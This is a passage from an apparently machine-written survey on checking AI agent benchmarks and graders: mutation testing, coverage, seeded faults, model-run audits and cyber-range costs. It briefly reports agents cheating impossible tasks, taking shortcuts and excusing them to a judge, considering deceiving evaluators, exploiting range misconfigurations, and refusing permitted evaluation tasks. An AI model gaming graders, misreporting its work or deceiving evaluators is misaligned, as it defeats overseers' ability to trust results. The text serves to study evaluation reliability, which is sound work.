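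Meta can also tolerate the remaining errors because engineers see only the new tests. Each of these tests has already killed a mutant, which proves that the mutant wasn't equivalent. An undetected equivalent mutant wastes computing time but doesn't distort a score.

Google's filter removes mutants that aren't worth a developer's time, whether or not they are equivalent, so the rise in useful mutants from 15% to 89% doesn't measure how well the filter recognises equivalence. Petrović and colleagues accept that it will also hide some mutants that matter, because there are always far more mutants than developers could look at. That is reasonable when the aim is to suggest tests, but in an audit of a grader, a hidden mutant could be the only one that would have exposed a missing check.

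### Thirty-six wrong exclusions

While checking GateTruth, the chip-design benchmark and audit program, Bhadra found that excluding mutants by hand can go badly wrong. An early version of the program reported that all 60 of the benchmark's own testbenches caught at least 95% of mutants, but on 12 of the tasks it had left out mutants that Bhadra had reasoned were equivalent.

Bhadra later ran the 72 excluded mutants, and the testbenches killed 36 of them. No test can kill an equivalent mutant, so the reasoning for excluding them was wrong in at least half of the cases. Some of the other 36 may also be real faults that the testbenches missed.

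Restoring the mutants reduced the number of testbenches above the minimum from 60 to 49. A second correction, unrelated to equivalence, reduced it to the final figure of 46. The program had counted mutants that didn't compile, and mutants that only a separate mathematical check had caught, as caught by the testbenches.

Bhadra had revised ten testbenches to reach the 95% target, partly by excluding mutants, and seven of the ten are now below it again. At scores this high, excluding a surviving mutant raises the score almost as much as catching it, so anyone with a target to meet has a reason to classify mutants as equivalent when they are not.

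GateTruth no longer excludes any mutants as equivalent. Its 60 testbenches together catch 1,105 of 1,149 mutants, or 96.2%. The mathematical check showed that four of the 44 survivors are real faults. If the other 40 were all equivalent, the score would be 1,105 out of 1,109, or 99.6%. The correct score must lie between these two figures, whichever of the 40 are equivalent.

### Damaged solutions that still work

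The same problem arises when evaluators damage a reference solution to test an agent benchmark. In the Veritas study, Zhang and colleagues used general rules to make damaged candidates for Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, without looking at what the graders checked. They cut the reference script short, deleted its last working line, or altered one of the files it produced, for example by raising a number by 10%, removing a record or flipping a comparison. The official tests accepted about a third of these candidates, and the team checked by hand any that weren't plainly the same as the reference.

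| | Terminal-Bench | TB-Science |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged candidates | 133 | 146 |
| Rejected by the official tests | 89 | 100 |
| Accepted, same effect as the reference | 15 | 18 |
| Accepted, different but still correct | 19 | 23 |
| Accepted, but break a requirement | 10 | 5 |

In the 15 Terminal-Bench and 18 TB-Science candidates with the same effect, the cut had removed something that didn't matter, such as a line that only printed a message. Including these, 34 of the 44 accepted Terminal-Bench candidates and 41 of the 46 accepted TB-Science candidates met every requirement of the task.

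One TB-Science task asks for a program that locates damage on a plate to within 2 cm. The team changed a "less than or equal to" in the reference program to "less than", which alters what the program does when a certain value is exactly zero. The altered program still located the damage accurately enough in all seven hidden tests. In mutation testing, a mutant is equivalent only if it always behaves like the original. But a task usually leaves some choices open, so a solution can behave differently from the reference and still be correct. Someone has to compare the solution with the instructions to find out whether it is correct.

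The remaining 10 and 5 candidates are wrong because each breaks a requirement that the official tests don't check. An agent that made the same mistake would pass, so these count as grader defects. They affect six Terminal-Bench tasks and three TB-Science tasks.

The hand check greatly lowers the graders' apparent error rates. If all the damaged candidates were wrong, the Terminal-Bench graders would have a false-pass rate of 33% (44 of 133). Excluding the 34 that the hand check found to be correct, the rate is 10% (10 of 99). On TB-Science, it falls from 32% to 5%. These lower rates assume that every rejected candidate was wrong. The team checked by hand only the candidates whose verdicts differed from the expected ones, so it would not have noticed if the graders had rejected a harmless change.

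Even deleting part of a solution doesn't always make it wrong. On DeepSWE, the team found 50 tasks where the reference fix still got full marks after losing one line. On at least 18 of them, the line was a comment or documentation. The team therefore reports only its results from removing whole sections.

### Correct solutions that look different

The mutation score excludes equivalent mutants because they can't show whether a test catches faults. They are still useful for checking whether a grader accepts correct work, which matters more when a low score is the evidence that a model is safe. A harmless variant is a correct solution that differs from the reference, so its known answer is a pass. If the grader rejects it, the evaluation has missed a success.

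Undecidability is less of an obstacle here. It can be very hard to tell whether two given programs are equivalent, but it is often easy to construct an equivalent of a given program, as Zhang and colleagues did by adding look-ups to the τ²-bench solutions. However, the variants that are easiest to prove correct tend to resemble the reference.

A reworded answer is a harder test for a grader that reads text. The AI judge in MCP-Atlas rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 of 500 tasks. It also gave less than full marks to the reference answer itself on 25 tasks, so the rewording may not explain all 47 rejections. Graders that are ordinary programs can also reject correct answers. One in Agents' Last Exam gives a score of 0 to standard syntax for SLURM, a program that schedules work on shared computers.

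A grader can also miss successes because it requires proof that two things are equivalent. In three GateTruth tasks, an agent has to make a circuit faster or reduce its power use without changing what it does. The grader tries to prove that the old and new circuits behave identically. Bhadra explains that the grader's method needs matching points in the two circuits, so it can fail if the agent has renamed many parts. It also can't handle retiming, a standard way to speed up a circuit by moving its storage elements.

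None of the seven models Bhadra tested solved any of these three tasks. In four of the 21 attempts, the proof ran past its 60-second limit, and the grader stopped without measuring whether the new circuit was fast enough. Bhadra therefore describes the tasks as unsolved only for the kinds of change the grader can verify.

### Repaired targets that an agent can still break into

In a cyber evaluation, the altered program may be the target itself. Removing the target's intended vulnerability may not make every attack fail, because an agent may exploit a different flaw, as some agents did in ExploitGym and AgentCyberRange.

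A repaired target is a weaker control than the conflicting tasks in ImpossibleBench, which no program can pass without cheating. To show that nobody can break into a real application, an evaluator would have to rule out every other flaw in it. If the evaluator counts each success on a repaired target as a false pass, some real break-ins will count as grader errors.

Whether a change to a target is harmless also depends on what an attacker can observe. Kushigian and colleagues ruled out tests based on timing, so under their definition a mutant that gives the same answers more slowly is equivalent. But some attacks in CVE-Bench extract information from a database by making it pause. For those attacks, a change that affects only timing could determine whether the agent succeeds.

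## Coverage, and how seeded faults compare with real ones

A mutant can also survive because no test runs the line it changes. Coverage measures how much of a program, or of an evaluation, the tests use. Measuring it takes one run of the tests instead of one run per mutant, but a test can run a faulty line and still pass.

### What each measure counts

Programmers usually measure statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run, or branch coverage, the share of the alternative paths at each decision that the tests take. Modified condition coverage is stricter because it requires the tests to try every combination of the conditions in a decision, which means eight combinations for three yes-or-no conditions.

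The original two tests for `larger` score 100% on all three measures, because together they take every path. They still miss the mutant that always returns the first number.

Evaluators can count other things in the same way:

| What the measure counts | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| Lines or branches of code that the tests run | A wrong result that no test compares with the right answer |
| Grader checks that affect the verdict on at least one control | A requirement that has no check, or a check that is too strict |
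| Tools that the tasks use, and hand-overs between agents | A fault that appears only with certain inputs, such as a top-up on a suspended phone line |
| Attack stages or classes of vulnerability that have at least one task | A broken task, or an agent that can manage each stage but not all of them in sequence |

A benchmark can have full coverage on one of these measures and little on another. For example, CVE-Bench's reference exploits together cover all eight attack goals, but they cover only one goal in each task.

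Yadav measured coverage for the customer-service mutants by counting the tasks that involved the altered rule or tool. When the airline agent received only the first 40% of its policy, the change affected 51 of the 90 generated tasks, but the pass rate fell by just 2 points. The reverse happened with a retail agent that always transferred customers to a human. None of the 48 hand-written tasks mentioned transfers, so coverage was zero, but the pass rate fell by 17 points and the mutant counted as detected. This is possible because an agent can transfer the customer during any task, even one that doesn't mention transfers.

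The kinds of task also mattered. A set of 30 airline tasks with only straightforward requests detected none of the seven mutants. Yadav then drew 20 sets of the same size that also included edge cases and awkward but harmless requests, and five of these sets detected the agent that always transferred customers. Those sets also covered a different mix of rules, so the added variety may not fully explain the difference.

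### Why high coverage can mislead

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested whether suites with higher coverage catch more faults. They took five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code, and drew random subsets of each program's tests, 1,000 at each size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on) and 31,000 in all. For each subset they measured coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

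Inozemtseva and Holmes ranked test suites by coverage and by mutants killed, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across the five programs, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95. However, suites with more tests usually cover more code and kill more mutants, so suite size could explain some of the correlation. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell. For the Apache POI library it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size and the coverage measure, and for the Joda Time library it fell from about 0.85 to almost zero.

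They also counted the mutants killed as a share of those in code that the suite had run, which measures how thoroughly a suite checks the code it reaches. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between this share and coverage was generally low. For one program, a database called HSQLDB, it was negative (−0.35) even before they controlled for size, so suites that ran more of the code tended to check it less thoroughly. Stricter kinds of coverage didn't help, because all three kinds ranked the suites almost identically.

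Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant that survived a program's full test suite was equivalent, so they excluded 35% of the mutants for Apache POI. Some of those probably did change the program's behavior in ways the developers' tests missed, which makes the study's kill rates less reliable.

Rahul Gopinath and colleagues reached a different conclusion at the same conference. They analysed the complete test suites of about 250 Java projects and found a strong correlation between statement coverage and mutants killed. Adding suite size did not improve their predictions. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) later examined the conflict. Gopinath and Holmes, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute, were both co-authors.

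Chen and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't hold suite size fixed. Developers choose tests deliberately, perhaps writing one for each function, so the number of tests rises with coverage, and small suites with very high coverage are very rare. Comparing only suites of equal size removes much of the difference that covering more code makes in practice. This is a good objection to the near-zero correlations, but it doesn't justify a coverage target, since a team can still reach 100% with tests that check very little.

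Counting the results that tests check may be more informative than counting the lines they run. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) cites a study of Java programs by Zhang and Mesbah on assertions, the statements in a test that compare a result with its expected value. The number of assertions and their coverage both correlated strongly with a test suite's ability to find faults. In an agent benchmark, the nearest equivalent is the share of grader checks that affect a verdict, which an evaluator can find by deleting the checks one at a time.

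### From a faulty tool to a wrong verdict

Bellibatlu and colleagues use three terms to trace how far a known fault in a tool can affect the scores:

- A task is exposed if its grader reads data that the fault could have made wrong.
- A run reaches the fault if it uses the tool under the conditions that trigger it.
- A verdict changes if the grader decides differently than it would have with a correct tool.

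The three counts differ widely in their example, a tool in the airline section of τ²-bench that cancels a booking without freeing the seats. The grader compares the whole final database with the expected one, so all 50 airline tasks are exposed. Only seven of the reference solutions cancel a booking, and none reaches the fault, because none cancels a flight that it booked earlier in the same run.

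The researchers then added a booking and its cancellation to those seven solutions. One wouldn't run because the customer had too many reservations. The other six reached the fault. The seats stayed taken after the cancellation with the original tool and became free with a repaired one. But all six runs got a failing verdict with either tool, because the extra booking had already made the database differ from the expected one.

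Rerunning the reference solutions could not have changed a verdict either. The benchmark produces the expected database by running the reference solution with the same faulty tool, so any error would appear in both databases and they would still match.

A benchmark's maintainers can use the number of exposed tasks to decide where to look, but not to determine how many scores are wrong. The fault in the phone-data tool exposes 1,135 of the 2,285 telecom tasks, but no reference solution reaches it, and verdicts changed only for solutions that the researchers had altered to trigger it.

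An audit can't determine whether there is a fault if no test call produces the state needed to check for it. Of the 180 conditions in the τ²-bench contracts, 96 got no verdict for this reason. The figure was 11 of 60 for the first seven AgentDojo tools audited, and 4 of 27 for MM-ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tool use with images. Bellibatlu and colleagues include these conditions in the total instead of reporting only the ones they could test.

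They also made 465 mutants of five telecom tools in which they had found no defects. None of the mutants behaved differently from the original tools in the tests, because the test calls used placeholder values that the tools rejected. The checking program missed no faults, but only because the tests exposed none.

### Do mutants resemble real bugs?

Tests with seeded faults assume that those faults are representative of real ones. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that the usual mutation rules may produce too many simple arithmetic and logic errors and too few faults in algorithms and data structures.

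A planted fault can be useful without looking like a real bug, however, as long as tests that catch one also catch the other. Andrews (2005) compared mutants with known faults in several programs and found the two similar. Hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones, so they can make a test suite look worse than it is, although in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge they probably had the opposite effect.

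In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. They used tests written by developers and tests produced by three automatic generators. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more of the real bugs. The correlation was moderate to strong, and it remained when they controlled for coverage. Mutant detection also predicted real bug detection better than statement coverage did.

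In 2018, Mike Papadakis and colleagues examined whether suite size explained this correlation. They drew 10,000 suites of fixed sizes and 10,000 of random sizes for each of 231 bugs of the same kind, according to Chen and colleagues. The correlation was moderate to strong when they ignored size but weak or negligible when they controlled for it.

The objection to fixing the size applies here too. Chen and colleagues built some suites by adding only tests that increased coverage, and others by adding only tests that killed more mutants. The suites built to kill mutants found more of the 231 bugs, but they were also much larger, so this comparison alone can't show whether mutants led to better tests or just more of them.

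Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated the work with tests written by AI. They gave 11 language models 318 pieces of Java code, each in a buggy and a repaired version, and asked for tests of both versions. Two of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, so there were 13 set-ups, which together produced 101,123 tests. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired code and failed on the buggy code.

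For tests written from the repaired code, the average mutation score and the share of real bugs detected had a correlation of 0.86 across the 13 set-ups, and the figure for branch coverage was the same. Suite size made little difference. Among suites by the same model, however, the correlations were weak, and those for coverage were mostly below 0.2. A mutation score might therefore help a benchmark's developers choose a model to write their graders, but it would be little help in deciding which of that model's graders to trust. The correlations of 0.86 are also somewhat uncertain, since they come from only 13 data points.

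When the models worked from the buggy code, coverage was a poor guide in every comparison. One piece of code was meant to compare two texts but wrongly treated them as different if they were stored in different formats. A model that saw this code wrote a test requiring the wrong answer. Mutation testing couldn't help, because it starts with tests that pass on the original program, and a test that exposes the bug fails on that program. A grader written from a faulty reference solution could contain the same kind of error and still get a good mutation score.

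Most of this evidence comes from one collection of Java bugs, Defects4J, which Just, Papadakis, Chen and Zhao all used. It supports using mutants as a rough measure of how well tests find ordinary programming errors, but it doesn't show that a damaged reference solution resembles an AI agent's mistakes, let alone its attempts to cheat.

### Defects found without planting any

Seeded faults can also be judged against the defects that people and models find by reading benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model read each task's instructions, files and grading rules, but saw no attempts to solve it. It reported a major problem, one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks, and only minor problems in another 15.1%.

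The rate of major problems was 13.2% for mathematics, 14.1% for coding, 20.6% for agents and tool use, and 42.2% for safety and alignment. About half of the problems in the safety benchmarks were in grading, often because an AI judge was unreliable or the tests covered too little. In mathematics, where numerical answers are easy to check, 65% of the major problems were in the instructions.

These rates may be too high, because the auditor makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared an earlier model's findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had made independently. In this test, the auditor also read records of agents' attempts. It found 14 of the 21 problems exactly and 3 more in part. Only 58.3% of its findings exactly matched a repair. Some of the others were real defects that the maintainers had missed, but 25.7% is still best read as the share of tasks that a model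 flagged.

Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This could be because the defects were causing missed successes, or because the model was more likely to flag hard tasks.

BenchGuard, another auditing system, found fewer defects, but they are better confirmed. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used it on the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench and found 12 defects, all of which the benchmark's authors confirmed. They and nine subject experts had already reviewed the tasks several times. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another. In a second, the instructions asked for chemical structures in a standard notation, but the grader checked for drug names.

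BenchGuard found the 12 defects itself, so they can't show how many others it missed. To estimate that, Tu and colleagues used 50 biology tasks that experts had separately reviewed. The experts had revised 17 of the tasks to fix 24 problems, and five models together found 20 of the 24.

Some defects are easier to see in an agent's attempts. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 56 research tasks by 42 physicists. Each contributor had to run leading agents on a task at least three times, and a reviewer then checked the records for attempts that had been wrongly passed or failed. Common problems included tolerances that rejected a correct physical model and instructions that agents could reasonably misunderstand.

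You and colleagues also had a second AI judge regrade attempts from the first round of testing. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the original judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, on almost all of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, but was more lenient towards other Claude models. People also read all 168 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts in the main evaluation and mostly attributed its failures to weak reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, so its low scores there seem to reflect real limits.

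OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, uses scripts that people wrote to check each task. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such scripts can misjudge tasks with several valid solutions. It proposes a second agent that reads the record of an attempt and inspects the computer if the record doesn't show whether the attempt succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of the tasks as the acting agent and had a success rate of 83.1% as the checking agent. A checker that is wrong about one time in six can flag verdicts for a person to review, but it shouldn't overrule the script automatically.

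Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should always read the logs, the records of what the agent saw and did. A log can show that an agent refused a task, or stopped without explanation, when the score shows only a failure. The distinction matters in dangerous capability evaluations because a model that refuses to attack a server may still be able to. Logs can also reveal problems when the result is correct, such as an agent that considered deceiving the evaluators before answering honestly.

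### How much of this seeding could catch

Known-answer controls could have exposed some of these defects but not others:

| Defect | Example | Control that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete environment | The task requires a program that isn't installed | The reference solution, if it uses that program |
| Grader too lenient | The tests accept a plainly wrong output | An idle agent or a near-miss |
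| Grader too strict | The tests reject an output for lacking a final line break | A correct solution that differs from the reference |
| Wrong expected answer | The reference solution contains an error | An answer that someone works out independently |
| Instructions that contradict the grader | The grader looks for drug names instead of chemical notation | A solution that someone writes from the instructions alone |
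| Refusal scored as inability | The agent declines to attempt the task | None of the controls described so far |

The most common controls (reference solutions, idle agents and near-misses) cover only the first two rows well. In the drug-name task, a reference solution that printed names would pass, while an idle agent and a near-miss with a name missing would both fail. Every control would give the expected result, but an agent that followed the instructions would still fail. Many of the grader defects in the software-revival benchmark were of this kind.

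ImpossibleBench planted contradictions between instructions and tests, but used them to count cheating rather than to check whether an audit would detect them. The auditing studies don't measure how many of the defects they found a set of seeded faults would have caught. The table is therefore a judgment about types of defect and can't be turned into a percentage.

Seeding is useful because it gives a lower bound on the number of gaps in a grader with little effort. If a grader passes a solution that lacks a required step, it has a gap even if no agent has ever found it. Evaluators can discover the gap before any agent succeeds, which helps when they expect every agent to fail. The bound doesn't extend to the number of wrong scores, because agents may never submit the kind of attempt that the grader wrongly passes.

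The objection to seeding is that it tests only for faults its designers imagined. Kirgis and colleagues similarly say that benchmark designers can't anticipate every exploit. The contract checker's results support this objection, since it missed nearly all the changes made by a mutation tool that took no account of the checker's six classes of defect.

Auditors who read an evaluation to find faults are also limited by the faults they can imagine. Bellibatlu and colleagues examined the 27 defect categories in three published audits, including BenchGuard and the audit of 168 benchmarks. None described a tool that reports a change it never made, although an auditor might still notice such a fault. Logs can show a fault only if some agent has reached it.

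The methods can also find different faults in the same code. Bellibatlu and colleagues' simple scan, which reads a tool's code without running it, flagged 14 of the 17 places where they had confirmed a fault. One fault it missed is that AgentDojo's calendar tool leaves cancelled events on display. The checking program found this fault by running the tool.

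## What validation costs for a cyber suite

Running several kinds of control on one suite catches more faults than running a single kind, but it costs more. Evaluators have to pay for people to write and check solutions, computers to run the environments, and model usage whenever an agent attempts a task. They also need people to settle disputed verdicts, and they have to repeat runs to tell real differences from chance.

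### Controls that need no model

Most known-answer controls don't use a model at all:

| Control | Preparation | Model use |
|---|---|---|
| Idle agent | Almost none | None |
| Reference solution | Someone writes a working attack and keeps it working | None |
| Near-miss or harmless variant | A person or program alters the reference solution, and someone checks any surprising verdicts | None |
| Deleted grader check | Someone edits the grader and reruns the other controls | None |
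| Known attack on a repaired build | Someone maintains a second copy of the target | None |
| Impossible task | Someone alters the task and confirms that known solutions fail | An agent attempts every task |
| Weakened agent | Someone removes a tool or an instruction | Both versions of the agent attempt the tasks, usually many times |

The reference solution is the expensive part of the first five, because three of the others depend on it. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025 that each CVE-Bench task took 5 to 24 person-hours, so all 40 would take 200 to 960 hours, or five to 24 working weeks for one person. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that is $20,000 to $96,000. The hours include setting up the vulnerable application, which the benchmark needed anyway, so the solutions alone cost less. But the team also dropped vulnerabilities it couldn't reproduce, and any time spent on those would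 be extra.

A cyber range, a simulated network that an agent has to attack, costs more than a single vulnerable application. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why AISI had trouble finding suitable ranges. A realistic range needs several operating systems, firewalls, monitoring tools, and clues that make sense across the network. The people who can build one are mostly busy defending real networks. AISI runs its ranges as virtual machines on its own powerful servers. It also pays people to attempt its custom challenges, to compare their performance with that of models.

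Even following the intended route through a cyber range takes time. AISI estimates, according to The Decoder, that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A script could repeat the attack, but someone has to work it out first. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route, so its design doesn't include a reference solution.

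### What an agent's attempts cost

In July 2026, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, published the cost of running Cybench on a range of models. Each model attempted 39 challenges three times, or 117 attempts in all, with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt:

| Model | Total model cost | Success rate | Attempts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $42.47 | 94.1% | 7 |
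| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $48.88 | 86.4% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $94.58 | 76.2% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.55 | 9.4% | 106 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $1.64 | 0.0% | 117 |

The two cheapest runs barely measure capability, because the models refused nearly everything. Kassianik and colleagues score refusals as failures but report them separately, and they warn that Fable 5's score of zero doesn't show a lack of skill. So an unusually low bill can be a sign that an evaluation has gone wrong.

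Spending limits can also cause missed successes. When Kassianik and colleagues recalculated DeepSeek v4 Flash's results with a limit of $0.80 per attempt, its success rate fell from 86.4% to 76.1%. The lower limit would have saved about $18 but missed about 12% of the successes recorded under the higher one. The dollar figures leave out servers, storage and the time people spend reviewing results.

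Attempts on a range are far more expensive. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429.

This difference matters because validation takes many runs. By Bhardwaj's formula, an evaluator needs about 215 runs of each version of an agent, or 430 in total, to detect a fall in its pass rate from 90% to 80%. Those runs would cost about $156 at GPT-5.5's average of 36 cents per Cybench attempt. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on Zero Energy, they would cost about $72,000 and take more than 6,600 hours of running time. An evaluator can afford to weaken an agent and look for a small change in its score on short tasks, but can hardly afford to on a large range.

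People's time is again the larger cost when verdicts are in dispute. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, for a total of at least 828 reviews. In the Cybench cheating study, people settled only the disagreements between an AI judge and a program. This saves a great deal of reading, but nobody catches the mistakes that the judge and the program both make.

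### What 40 correct verdicts show

Suppose an evaluator runs 40 known successes and the grader passes all of them. This doesn't prove that the grader never misses a success, since it might have missed the forty-first. If the true miss rate is m and the controls are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

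For 40 controls the bound is 7.2%. Statisticians often use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound at 3/n, or 7.5% here. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column shows what the controls would cost if each took as long as a CVE-Bench task:

| Known successes, all passed | Upper bound on miss rate | Rule of three | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
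| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 50–240 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 100–480 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% | 200–960 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 500–2,400 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 1,500–7,200 |

To halve the bound, an evaluator has to roughly double the work. One failure among the 40 would raise the bound to about 11%.

These bounds are optimistic, partly because developers normally keep working on a task until its reference solution passes. Any finished suite should therefore score 40 out of 40 on the day of its release. The same problem arises when an evaluator finds one failure, repairs the task and runs the control again. The new pass shows that the repair worked, but it doesn't justify a bound of 7.2%, because the formula is valid only if the controls had no influence on the suite.

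The formula also assumes that the controls are a random sample of the successes agents would produce, which reference solutions are not. The people who write them often wrote the grader too, know the intended route and start on a clean machine. This is why CVE-Bench's own exploit passed on a fresh target, while the grader could crash on a disturbed one.

SWE-bench Verified shows how large the gap can be. The developers' fix passes the tests in all 500 of its tasks, which would give a bound of 0.6%. Yet OpenAI's reviewers examined only 138 tasks and found about 49, nearly a tenth of the benchmark, whose tests required unstated details. Those tests don't reject every correct fix, so the two percentages measure different things, but no one could have estimated the size of the problem from the bound.

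More varied solutions would improve the sample, but in a cyber suite, a second way to attack the same target may take as long to develop as the first.

### Sampling and automatic task building

Running only a sample of the mutants is the simplest way to reduce the work of mutation testing. Google's rule of one mutant per line is a form of sampling, and it removed about nine-tenths of the mutants. A random sample of 100 mutants would estimate a mutation score of 80% to within about 8 percentage points, even if the tool could make many thousands. But a sample of that size would probably miss a rare gap. If only one mutant in 1,000 would expose a missing check, the sample has about a 10% chance of including such a mutant.

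Language models can also build the tasks. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that turns a public vulnerability report into a complete task, with instructions, environment, tests and reference solution. The agent being tested has to repair a vulnerability, not attack it, so the results may not carry over to attack suites.

The process includes known-answer controls. Before the system applies the reference repair, the vulnerability test must fail and the tests of normal functions must pass. Afterwards, all of them must pass. The agent that builds the environment can't see the tests or the solution, which makes it harder for the agent to build an environment that merely satisfies them.

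Luo and colleagues compared the results with 215 tasks security experts had built by hand. In the experts' environments, 95% of CVE-Factory's repairs passed the experts' tests. In CVE-Factory's environments, 96% of the experts' repairs passed CVE-Factory's tests, but this figure excludes cases where those tests were clearly stricter than the experts'. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the flaw had more than one valid fix and the tests expected a particular one. For an evaluator worried about missed successes, those exclusions and failures are the cases to look at first.

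The system did less well on recent vulnerabilities that no expert had prepared. It reported success on 499 of 554 attempts, but people checked these by hand and rejected 187, or 37%. In 94 of the rejected tasks, the agents had built an imitation of the vulnerable software, sometimes because the original was no longer available. Others had tests that searched the code for certain text instead of running an attack. The 312 confirmed tasks are 56% of all attempts. Luo and colleagues give a success rate of 66.2% because they exclude vulnerabilities that they judged impossible to reproduce.

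All 499 had passed the system's automatic checks. A repair can work on an imitation program, so a passing reference solution doesn't show that the task involves the real vulnerability.

CVE-Factory took an average of 48 minutes per task, which Luo and colleagues compare with the 5 to 24 hours for CVE-Bench to get a speed-up of 6 to 30 times. The comparison flatters the system, since CVE-Bench's hours produced working attacks and CVE-Factory's minutes leave out the hand check. (The paper also states that 20 parallel workers finished the 215 tasks in under five hours, but at 48 minutes each they would have needed more than eight.)

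A model may be able to do some of the hand checking. The first AI judge that Luo and colleagues tried wrongly approved 16 of 70 cases, mainly because it accepted other agents' written excuses for taking shortcuts. They then gave it ten categories of fault to look for, worked examples and an instruction to ignore such excuses. In a further check, its verdicts matched people's on all 500 vulnerabilities. If any of those 500 influenced the new instructions, the judge might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

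### Audits by language models

An auditing model can read a whole suite quickly, but a person still has to confirm what it reports. To stay within budget, Wang and colleagues had to limit the number of tasks they audited. Reviewers checked 56 of the major problems the model reported and fully agreed with 73%, or 91% counting partial agreement. At the rate of major problems the audit found in agent benchmarks, a 40-task suite would have about eight flagged tasks, few enough to check by hand. Checking all 14,024 major problems reported in the whole audit would take more than 2,300 hours at ten minutes each.

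An audit that reads only the task files costs less than one that also reads agents' attempts, because nobody has to run the agents. But across the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both ways, the files-only audit found on average only 53% of the major problems that the fuller audit found. Reviewers fully agreed with 92% of a sample of 25 problems that the fuller audit had found in SWE-bench Verified. If an evaluator already has records of agents' attempts from ordinary runs, using them in the audit is probably worth the extra reading.

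### How soon a suite wears out

All this work has to be repeated when models master the suite. A suite that takes 960 hours to build averages 80 hours of work a month if it stays useful for a year, but 320 if it lasts three months.

Cyber suites have recently been closer to the short end. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest was Zero Energy, whose network has three separate sections and stronger security controls. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building it.

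AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December 2026 that both models had solved the range in every completed run. Faisal reports 11 and 12 runs, and says the fastest cost about $50. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Before the newer models succeeded, an evaluator could have wondered whether the range had caused its failures, since there was no planted route to show that the range could be beaten. The newer models' 23 successes rule that out, but they don't show that the range worked as designed. Zorz reports that a router misconfiguration let the agent reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which gave it a better starting position than AISI had intended.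 AISI had also switched off some Windows security features because they didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines.

Other suites are saturating at different rates. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the "elite" tier.

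Validation is hardest in the elite tier, where a missed success would matter most. No model has solved those challenges, so model results can't confirm that they are solvable, and a challenge without a planted flaw may have no known solution to run. Once models begin to solve a tier, their successes provide evidence that it works with little extra work, but the tier is by then becoming less useful as evidence of what models can't do.

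Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". The article also cites David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, who says his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI attack testing, so Slater has an interest in making this claim, but AISI's experience points the same way.

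### Keeping agents inside the test

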